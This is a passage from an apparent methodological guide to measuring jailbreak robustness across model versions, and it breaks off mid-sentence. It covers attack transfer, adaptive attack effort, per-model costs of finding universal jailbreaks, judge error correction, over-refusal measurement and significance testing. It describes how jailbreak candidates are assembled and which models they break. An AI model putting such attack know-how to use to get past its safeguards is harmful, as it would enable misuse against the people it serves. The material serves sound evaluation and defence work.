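Across the 380 source-target pairs, an attack's strength on the source model better predicted its success on the target when the two models were more similar. No very similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so strong transfer doesn't require similarity.

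A correlation like this could have other causes, such as two models sharing a developer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to increase similarity directly. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In the largest of three experiments, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, strong attacks on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

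This is decent evidence that shared representations help attacks transfer, but it is far from conclusive. There were only three teacher–student pairs, and training on a teacher's answers changes a student in many ways, any of which might help attacks transfer. The researchers also chose the layer for measuring similarity because it predicted transfer best, which makes the correlation look stronger, and the instructions they used to measure similarity came from the same collection as the student's training data. The relationship looked strongest among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were successive 70-billion-parameter Llama releases. Chang and colleagues found that the particular pretraining run largely determines which prompts break a model, which is another reason not to assume that similar models share every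 vulnerability.

Testers should replay attacks that worked reliably on the old version, not ones that worked once in ten tries. If a reliable attack fails on a closely related model, such as a lightly fine-tuned copy, something relevant to safety has probably changed. Failure on a release that the developer rebuilt from scratch may only mean that the attack doesn't suit the new model.

### Searching afresh on each version

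An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the attacker develops it on the model under test, usually by trying something, reading the answer and adjusting. Timm and colleagues distinguish adaptive from static attacks by whether the attacker observes the target's responses. A program that rewrites a request once without seeing the target's response is therefore a static attack, even if the rewriting is sophisticated.

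A new release can resist replayed attacks but fail against adaptive ones for two reasons. The developer may have trained it on the known attacks, which leaves it vulnerable to close variants, and an attacker who can see the model's answers will look for those. Or the old attack may have depended on details of the old weights. A string of odd characters tuned to one set of weights can stop working on the next for reasons unrelated to safety. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* sensibly tests generalisation with both 15 attack families left out of training and two more attacks that adapt to the model.

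The comparison is fair only if attackers put the same effort into both versions. Each new attack idea is another chance to succeed, just as each repeated attempt at one request is. If each idea has a 1% chance of working, a team that tries 50 has a 39% chance of finding a working attack, and a team that tries 500 has a 99% chance. If attackers have had a year with the old release and a week with the new one, they will have found more working attacks on the old one even if the two are equally vulnerable.

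Giving each release the same attack effort requires choosing a unit of effort. An equal number of queries isolates the model's resistance. An equal amount of money may be closer to what an attacker faces, but it buys fewer queries to a release that costs more to run. If the unit is time, the order of testing matters, because a team that attacks the old version first has better ideas when it reaches the new one. Half the team should therefore start with each version. The team should also set aside some requests for the final score, because an attack refined on 50 requests will nearly always do better on those 50 than on new ones.

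The time needed to jailbreak a model can distinguish two versions even when testers eventually break both. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months for some models. The testers still broke every system, so a plain success rate would have been 100% before and after, hiding a large improvement. The subject of the harmful requests has to stay the same across versions, though, because jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

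Public competitions are another source of adaptive attacks. Gray Swan pays people to attack models whose names it hides, so nobody can concentrate on a famous one. In its November 2026 challenge, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

### The cost of a reusable attack

A method that keeps working across requests is much more useful to someone planning real harm than a single successful answer. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, measures how expensive such a method is to find. To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack must succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

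Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. Every model was tested with the same candidates. To save money, they first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining candidates on 24 new requests, again with a 50% pass mark, and then tried those that passed on the full set of 72, where the 75% threshold applied.

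How hard it is to find a universal jailbreak depends mainly on how many candidates an attacker has to try. Of 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 (about one in 16) and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro (about one in 56). The estimates also correct for near-duplicate candidates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the lower bound for the two models that resisted.

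| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. The 1,000 failures show that a universal jailbreak of this kind is rare, but do not rule one out.

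With the same method, expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. An average over all domains would have obscured this difference between domains. The fall from ten to zero is hard to interpret on its own because an attack counts as universal only above a threshold. The count would drop to zero if all ten attacks slipped from 78% to 72%, or if they stopped working altogether.

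FAR.AI acknowledges the test's limits. It left out adaptive attacks, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says the test was deliberately not made as hard as possible. The cost estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. The results are for each company's whole system, including its filters.

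They also describe the models of July 2026. By November, Gray Swan was testing successors such as GPT-6.2 Astra, against which 1.4% of single attempts succeeded in its chemical weapons test and 2.9% in its biological weapons test. Those rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, because the rates count individual successes, while the dollar figures give the cost of a method that works on most requests.

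### Which material answers which question

| Question about two versions | Material to use | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Has the newer version started answering plain harmful requests? | A fixed set of requests with no attack | Leakage, and requests that are not really harmful |
| Did the developer close the known holes? | Exact replay of attacks that were strong on the older version | Attacks that fail only because they no longer fit the new weights |
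| Did the fix cover the method or just the wording? | Fresh versions of the same attacks | Fresh versions that are weaker than the originals |
| Does the newer version reject anything that looks like a jailbreak? | Harmless requests put through the same attacks | Attacks so garbled that the model can't understand the request |
| Which version better resists a determined attacker? | Adaptive attacks, with an equal budget for each version | Unequal effort, or experience gained on the first version tested |
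| Which version makes a reusable attack more expensive to find? | One large pool of candidate attacks, run on both versions | The cut-off for "universal", and the lack of adaptive attacks |

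## Judging the answers

After running the attacks, a tester may have thousands of answers to judge. Careful human reading is slow and expensive, so most large tests use another language model as the judge. The attack success rate then depends on the judge as well as on the model under test, and an apparent difference between two versions can come from the judge or from the versions themselves.

### What counts as a success

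*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes how the criteria have changed. Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't open with a stock refusal phrase. This check takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but an answer without such a phrase can still be harmless. Other studies reused filters for toxic language, which can miss harmful answers in neutral wording.

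Most newer judges assess the content of an answer, but by different criteria. HarmBench's classifier decides whether the answer is an example of a specified harmful behaviour. StrongREJECT gives every refusal a zero and rates other answers on how convincing and specific they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, people rated answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful.

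The same answer can therefore get different verdicts:

| Answer | Refusal phrases | Willingness to comply | Real use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Harmless general overview | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Willing answer with instructions that don't work | Success | Success | Failure |
| Full harmful answer that opens with an apology | Failure | Success | Success |

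The third row matters a lot when the versions differ in ability. Suppose a heavily compressed copy agrees to more harmful requests than the original but gives worse instructions. If answers are scored on usefulness, the copy could look safer even though its safety training has weakened. Willingness is therefore the better criterion when the question is about safety training, while usefulness is better when it is about danger. Few judges measure usefulness directly, though, because an answer can be convincing and specific without being correct.

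### Safe answers that aren't refusals

Refusal detectors have become less suitable as developers have changed what they train models to do. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI had previously trained models to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The newer method multiplies a score for the answer's safety by a score for its helpfulness, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward and a bare refusal gets little. The model learns to give whatever general information the policy allows, or to decline and suggest an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research with similar aims.

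Suppose we use a refusal detector to compare two versions of a model that each give harmful answers to 10 of 100 requests. The older version refuses the other 90, while the newer one refuses 50 and gives a safe overview for 40. Their non-refusal rates are 10% and 50%, although they give the same number of harmful answers.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers, who didn't know which model was which, rated 90% of the newer kind of answer and 87% of the older kind as safe. They judged the newer kind more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older kind more helpful in 30%. A refusal detector would tend to count many of the more helpful answers as successful attacks.

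One remedy is to give the judge more than two labels. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses three: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) keeps two labels but assigns them with a model instead of a phrase list, and the model is instructed to count a polite explanation and redirection as a refusal. This instruction covers redirections but not safe partial answers.

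A graded score can show differences that a yes-or-no verdict hides. On prompts related to biological risk, Yuan and colleagues' automated grader rated 42.7% of the unsafe answers from OpenAI's earlier model o3 as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. An average score can hide differences too, since ten answers scoring 1 have the same total as twenty scoring 0.5, so it is better to publish the whole distribution.

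A tester has to judge both versions by the same criterion. OpenAI, for example, changed its policy on illicit behaviour to let models give broad overviews of some subjects they had previously refused to discuss. If a tester judged each model by the policy of its time, the same overview could count against the old model but not the new one.

### How a judge can create a difference

A judge makes mistakes even with a fixed criterion. Let a be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true successes that the judge identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

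True successes make up a share a of the answers, and the judge counts TPR·a of them. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge wrongly counts FPR·(1 − a) of those. On average, then:

measured rate = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ. In their example, the attack truly succeeds half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each.

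| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| Version B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The whole 14-point gap comes from the judge. Its 80% accuracy on both versions would not reveal this, because accuracy combines the two kinds of error.

If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both versions, the measured difference would be the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). As long as TPR is above FPR, such a judge makes a difference look smaller but can't create or reverse one. A mediocre judge with the same error rates on both versions can therefore be more reliable for comparing them than a better judge whose error rates vary.

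Judges' errors vary with the model being tested. In Song, Liu and colleagues' *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of attacks over several turns, Llama Guard (a model trained to detect unsafe content) gave attack success rates of 83% for DeepSeek-7B and 75% for GPT-4.1-mini. A general-purpose GPT judge gave 27% and 80%, reversing the order. The GPT judge's errors probably explain the reversal. On a sample labelled by people, it agreed with them on 91% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers but only 13% of DeepSeek-7B's, where it missed nearly all the harmful ones.

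Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar reversal within one model family. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Without human labels, these figures don't show which model was more vulnerable to the attack.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of false positives. Suppose a model refuses every time, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its answers as harmful. If those errors are independent, a best-of-100 test will report a success on 63% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in real tests. In one comparison, an attack that sent many randomly altered copies of each request had the highest raw success rate. It fell to last place after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its supposed successes that people had confirmed.

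### Correcting the measured rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For version A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for version B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, with error rates estimated from answers that people have labelled.

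Each version needs its own error rates. If a tester used version A's rates for both, version B's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula requires TPR and FPR to differ. The formula becomes unstable when they are close, because dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies every error in the numerator. A one-point error in the measured rate moves the result by 1.7 points when the difference is 0.6 and by 10 points when it is 0.1.

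*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with real models in which a judge's errors reversed a comparison. The test measured correctness on biology questions with known answers, but the arithmetic is the same. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models with shared error rates increased the false deficit to 33 points. Using separate error rates removed the false deficit but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. For Gemma's answers, the judge's TPR − FPR was only about 0.09.

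A different method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the human labels and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. Its estimate had the right direction, but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points. When the judge is this weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

Low attack success rates are also hard to measure accurately, and they are becoming more common as models improve. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the supposed successes are false. If the tester underestimates the FPR as 3%, the corrected rate is 3.3%, more than three times the true rate. If the measured rate is below the estimated FPR, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction for a different task,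 sets negative rates to zero. For a well-defended model, it may be better to have people check every supposed success.

### How well automated judges agree with people

Mu's comparison, from September 2026, tested six automated judges on the same human-labelled answers. Five of the judges are sets of instructions for a general-purpose model, and Mu ran all five on the same model so that differences in their results would come from the method. The sixth, HarmBench, used its own classifier.

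The JailbreakQR set has 400 answers from four models under five attacks. Three people labelled each answer. The JailMeter-Eva set has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, and is harder to judge because it leaves out plain refusals. Human labellers marked 73 of the 330 as successful attacks.

| Judge | Agreement, JailbreakQR | Agreement, JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
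| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| HarmBench | 88.3% | Third best |
| JailbreakBench | Among the lowest | 85.5% |

JADES also had the lowest false positive rate, at 5.8% and 3.9%. Mu suggests that the structured scoring in JADES and StrongREJECT works better than asking for a single overall verdict.

The higher agreement on the harder set is misleading. Since 257 of its 330 answers are failures, a judge that called everything a failure would agree with people 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge counted about 85 successes where people counted 73. The totals are fairly close only because about 30 false successes and 18 missed ones partly cancelled each other out. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison of two versions, those errors could look like real changes in behaviour.

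The judges ranked in broadly the same order on both sets. Mu concludes that the choice of judge can change conclusions about jailbreaks, but did not re-rank any attacks or models to show it. The reversals in *MultiBreak* and on the Claude models are more direct evidence of this. Each set comes from the creators of one of the six judges. JADES's lead is more convincing because it held on the set made for a rival, JailMeter.

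*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It compared four judges with human labels for answers from four open models under five attacks, and found average accuracy close to chance. With plain requests, HarmBench's classifier judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correctly and 58% of Gemma 27B's. However, the researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals, and then balanced the harmful and harmless answers. The figures therefore reflect difficult cases and would be higher on an ordinary test. The researchers also found that several judges could agree and still be wrong, so a majority vote among judges doesn't replace human labels.

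### Auditing the judge

Published accuracy figures come from other models and attacks, so a tester should check the judge on the answers from the current comparison. A sound audit has five steps:

1. Write down the criterion, with examples of borderline answers, before looking at the results.
2. For each version separately, draw a random sample of the answers that the judge counted as successes and another of those it counted as failures.
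3. Shuffle all the samples together and remove the version names and the judge's verdicts. Show the labellers the original request, without the attack wrapped around it, and the answer.
4. Have at least two people label each answer independently, and report how often they agree.
5. Estimate the TPR and FPR for each version, and publish both with their margins of error.

Checking a sample of the answers the judge labeled as failures is tedious, because most of them really are failures, but skipping them hides every success the judge missed. Suppose a judge labels 200 of one version's 1,000 answers as successes. People check 100 of those and confirm 70, which suggests about 140 real successes. They also check 100 of the 800 answers labeled as failures and find four successes, which suggests about 32 more. The estimated true success rate is 17.2%, and the judge has an estimated TPR of 81% and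 FPR of 7%. Checking only the answers labeled as successes would have given a rate of 14%.

The four missed successes are also the main source of uncertainty. Four in 100 is consistent with a true share of about 1% to 10%, or roughly 10 to 80 missed successes among the 800. If two versions differ by only a few points, the audit needs to be larger.

Simple agreement can flatter a judge when nearly all the answers are of one kind. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

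κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *MultiBreak*, Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% of DeepSeek-7B's answers, but κ was only 0.15. At least 86% of those answers were harmful, so a judge that flagged nearly everything would have agreed with people most of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, Llama Guard agreed with people 93% of the time, and κ was 0.83.

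Human labellers need checking too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave its hired labellers a ten-question test before they started. The researchers then reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports its judges' agreement with people separately for models with and without added defences. Reporting agreement separately for each version is also good practice, because a defence can change the style of an answer enough to confuse a judge.

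### Answers that stop too soon

A low length limit can cut an answer off before anything harmful appears, so a newer version that writes longer introductions can look safer than an older one that starts answering immediately.

A manual check of SORRY-Bench's judge in *MetaBreak* (2025) suggests that the end of an answer may influence the judge's verdicts too much. If so, cutting an answer off before its closing warning could change the verdict even though the harmful content stays the same.

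The software that runs a model usually records whether an answer finished or hit the limit, so a tester can report the number of cut-off answers for each version. The tester can also calculate the rate twice, counting undecided answers first as failures and then as successes. Suppose each version gets 200 requests. The older one has 44 successes and two undecided answers, so its rate is between 22% and 23%. The newer one has 30 successes and 20 undecided answers, so its rate is between 15% and 25%. The newer version may be safer, but the tester needs to rerun the requests that had undecided answers with a higher limit to find out.

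### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also have to measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) is a common test for this, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the safe prompts use alarming words in innocent contexts, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and that each has an unsafe counterpart. A model that reacts only to the words will refuse both.

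*Safe Transformer* (2026) shows why refusals need to be measured on both safe and unsafe prompts. It describes a model with an internal switch that marks each request as safe or unsafe. When the model set the switch itself, it refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 42% for the model it was built from. But it also refused 68% of the safe prompts, compared with about 5%. The gap between the two refusal rates fell from about 37 percentage points to 31.5. By that measure, the new model was much more likely to refuse but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

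Over-refusal can't be estimated from the rate of harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both in 21 open models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, another set of requests that look worse than they are, Llama 3 8B refused 11% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the toxic ones. Both rates were low for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.8% and 0.2%) and high for Airavata 7B (41% and 12%).

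The two judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful answers. Measuring over-refusal is therefore a fairly easy and dependable addition to a jailbreak test. If a new release has a lower attack success rate and refuses no more harmless requests than before, its developer has much stronger evidence that safety training has improved.

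## Telling a real difference from chance

Two equally vulnerable versions of a model will rarely have the same attack success rate, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Chance affects the result in several ways, and a published margin of error usually covers only one or two of them.

### Where chance comes in

The same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The prompts are themselves a sample of the harmful requests that people could make. An automated attack search usually starts from random choices and may find better attacks on one run than on another. Even the model is partly a product of chance, since training it again from a different random start would give different weights. Each kind of repetition measures a different one of these effects:

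| What the tester repeats | What the variation shows |
|---|---|
| The same prompts, with new answers | Chance in the sampled responses |
| The test, with new prompts from the same source | Chance in the choice of prompts |
| The attack search, from a new random start | Chance in the search |
| The training, from a new random start | Chance in the training run |
| The judging, on the same answers | Chance in the judge's verdicts |

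Rerunning the same prompts is the easiest way to repeat a test, but it can mislead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. Every rerun reproduces the two-point gap, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it. A tester can estimate this effect without a second set of prompts, because the spread of results across the existing prompts shows roughly how much a new set would change the average.

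Whether the choice of prompts matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population, so a difference between two models can be significant on the fixed set but not for the population. The smaller margin is enough for a developer checking whether 50 known jailbreaks still work, but nearly every other claim about safety training covers untested requests and needs the larger one.

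### How often the same request gets a different verdict

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how sampling affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

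Over all 20 answers, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label, depending on the model. The share was lower among the five answers at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

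Temperature zero should have removed the variation, but small numerical differences in the computation still changed some answers. The judge also added variation. When Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to a request, the judge labeled them inconsistently in 5.8% of cases, compared with 0.2% for Llama. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes judging each answer several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes many accidental false alarms, but it also discards some real successes and can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

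For Llama, Larsen also checked how often one answer's label matched the majority label of the five answers at the same temperature. They matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. When Larsen pooled all temperatures, one answer's label matched the majority label of the 20 answers on 92.5% of requests, so a single-answer test would mislabel about 7.5% of them. The resulting advice is to take one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, at least five at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures.

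These numbers are a reasonable guide for labelling individual requests, with some reservations. The majority included the single answer it was compared with, which makes the agreement look better than it would with fresh answers. Partial compliance also accounts for much of the instability. Reducing the labels to two cut the average share of requests with mixed labels from 24.9% to between 11.4% and 17.8%, depending on how partial answers were counted. A majority label also summarises an attack poorly, since a request that gets a harmful answer one time in five would count as refused.

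Collecting only one answer per request affects the overall success rate less than it affects the labels on individual requests. If a request breaks a version 20% of the time, one answer will count it as either always or never breaking that version, but over hundreds of requests these errors largely cancel out. Repeated answers are most useful when a tester wants to know which requests break a version, or to detect a small difference between two versions.

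### Why 4,000 answers are not 4,000 trials

Sending 400 prompts ten times each produces 4,000 answers, and it's tempting to calculate the margin of error as if they were 4,000 independent trials. But ten answers to one prompt mostly provide information about that prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for n prompts with K answers each:

variance of the measured rate = (B + W/K) / n

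B is the variance between prompts, which is large if safety training fails often on some prompts and hardly ever on others. W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the second term.

In one of Miller's examples, the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured rate) is then:

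| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 prompts, one answer each | 2.5 points |
| 400 prompts, ten answers each | 1.6 points |
| 400 prompts, unlimited answers | 1.4 points |
| 4,000 prompts, one answer each | 0.8 points |

The 4,000 answers in the second row give only about as much information as 1,000 independent trials. Treating them as independent would give an error of 0.8 points, half the correct figure. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this, because it changes the behaviour under test and can make the prompts differ more from each other.

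Published results can leave it unclear whether a rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card supports a rate of 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. It doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which can't be found by dividing four by 1,640 because four is the number of prompts.

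### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

When both versions get the same prompts, the tester can compare them on each one. Suppose versions A and B each answer 400 prompts once:

| | B breaks | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breaks | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| A holds | 10 | 330 | 340 |
| Total | 44 | 356 | 400 |

The attack success rates are 60/400 = 15% for A and 44/400 = 11% for B, a difference of four points. If we ignore the pairing and treat the rates as coming from two separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference is:

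√(0.15 × 0.85/400 + 0.11 × 0.89/400) = 2.4 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.7 to 8.7 points. Since this includes zero, the test appears inconclusive.

The paired calculation uses the 26 prompts that broke only A and the 10 that broke only B:

√(26 + 10 − (26 − 10)²/400) / 400 = 1.5 points

The interval now runs from about 1.1 to 6.9 points and excludes zero. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both versions and others are easy for both. This shared difficulty adds noise to each rate, but it cancels out in the difference.

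McNemar's test, published in 1947, addresses the same question. If the versions are equally vulnerable, a prompt that breaks only one of them is as likely to break A as B, so the 36 disagreements should behave like 36 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 10, in either direction, would then happen about 1% of the time, so p is about 0.01. This calculation assumes the versions are equally vulnerable, so p is not the probability that they are.

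In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend this test for checking whether a modified model has lost ability. They also show why the number of disagreements isn't enough evidence on its own. When they reran an unmodified Llama model, sometimes on other hardware or software, its score changed on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. In a test of 400 prompts, the same model would disagree with itself on about 5 to 11. The evidence against A is therefore the uneven split of the 36 disagreements, rather than their total.

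With several answers per prompt, the tester can calculate each version's success rate on each prompt, take the difference, and base the interval on the 400 differences. This can make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points before an unpaired test with one answer per problem detects the difference. Pairing the results and averaging over many answers reduces the detectable difference to two to four points.

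A tester can check the whole procedure by comparing a version with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this by giving every model the same questions twice. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected with a 5% error rate. If a procedure often finds differences between a model and itself, its intervals are too narrow.

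### When the test finds no difference

A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. With 35 requests from HarmBench, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. In one comparison, a model refused 87% of the requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards, but this 8-point drop was within the noise. Small rates are also hard to compare. Kaur calculates that an unpaired test with 400 prompts per version has only a 19% chance of detecting that a harm rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per version.

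To claim that two versions, A and B, are equally safe, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether A could be worse than B by at least the margin, and the other tests the reverse. If the tester can reject both possibilities, the versions are equivalent within that margin. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the two tests need no correction, because at most one of the two possibilities can be true.

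Suppose the 36 disagreements had split evenly, 18 to 18. Both versions would have a rate of exactly 13%, but the 90% interval would still run from −2.5 to 2.5 points. The versions would pass with a margin of three points and fail with a margin of two. Kaur's and Kaplan's warnings about small tests apply here too, and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed:

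n = d × (2.49/m)²

Here d is the share of prompts on which the versions disagree and m is the margin. If the true difference is zero, this formula gives about a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% Singh reports, because a chance error in either direction can make the test fail. An 80% chance requires replacing 2.49 with 2.93, which means about 1,900 prompts when d = 9% and the margin is two points. The number rises further if there is a real difference, and it quadruples if the margin is halved.

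Such claims rarely come with a margin chosen in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original, and none had declared one beforehand. A margin chosen after seeing the results proves little, because a tester can always find one wide enough to support the claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats a margin calculated from the data as an exclusion bound. In the example with the 18–18 split, a tester who hadn't chosen a margin beforehand could say that the results rule out a difference of more than 2.5 points, but couldn't declare the versions equivalent.

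*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something that matters in practice. For attack success rates, a suitable margin depends heavily on the starting rate. A margin of two points may be reasonable when attacks on the original model succeed 40% of the time, but it would allow a rate of 1% to nearly triple. With a large enough test, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that one way of running models as agents had a statistically significant effect on safety scores (p = 0.017), but the effect was within the paper's two-point margin.

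### When no attack succeeds

A well-defended version may resist every prompt in the test. If the true success rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%, so a clean result on 299 prompts excludes a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. It doesn't exclude a rate of 0.5%, which would produce a clean result 22% of the time. For a clean result on n prompts, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

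Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift our belief between two possible rates, a worse one p₁ and a better one p₀. The answer is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the worse rate divided by its probability under the better one:

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

After a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set, Λ is 0.77 for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the worse one a probability of about 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07, which is strong evidence for the better rate.

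To reduce the odds of the worse rate by a chosen factor τ, such as 0.1 for a tenfold reduction, the test needs:

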